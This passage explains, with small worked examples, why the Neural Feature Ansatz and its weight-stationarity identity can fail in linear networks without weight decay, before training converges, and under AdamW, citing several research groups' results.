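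The Neural Feature Ansatz can also fail in a linear network trained without weight decay, because any initial imbalance between layers persists throughout training. Suppose the first layer multiplies two features by 3 and 1, and the second multiplies the results by 3 and 9. The network multiplies both features by 9, so their diagonal entries in the AGOP are equal, but the squared first-layer weights are 9 and 1. With weight decay, the imbalance fades exponentially, as Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2024. Tansley and colleagues use that result to prove that the ansatz then holds in the limit of long training. Braun and colleagues similarly found that many different hidden layers can produce the same function, and that a small weight norm narrows the choice.

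Before convergence, the stationarity formula can be inaccurate even with strong weight decay. If the derivative of the penalised loss with respect to a weight is still D, the formula gives that weight with an error of D/(2λ). With 2λ = 0.0001, a remaining derivative of 0.001 causes an error of 10, far larger than most weights. This explains why, in Boix-Adsera and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the sum had a low correlation with WᵀW for most of training and then rose sharply to nearly 1.

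The identity also need not hold where AdamW's updates stop, because AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, rescales the loss gradients but applies weight decay separately. Anyone who wants to use these relations on a particular network can compare the two sides of the identity for one layer over the full training set.
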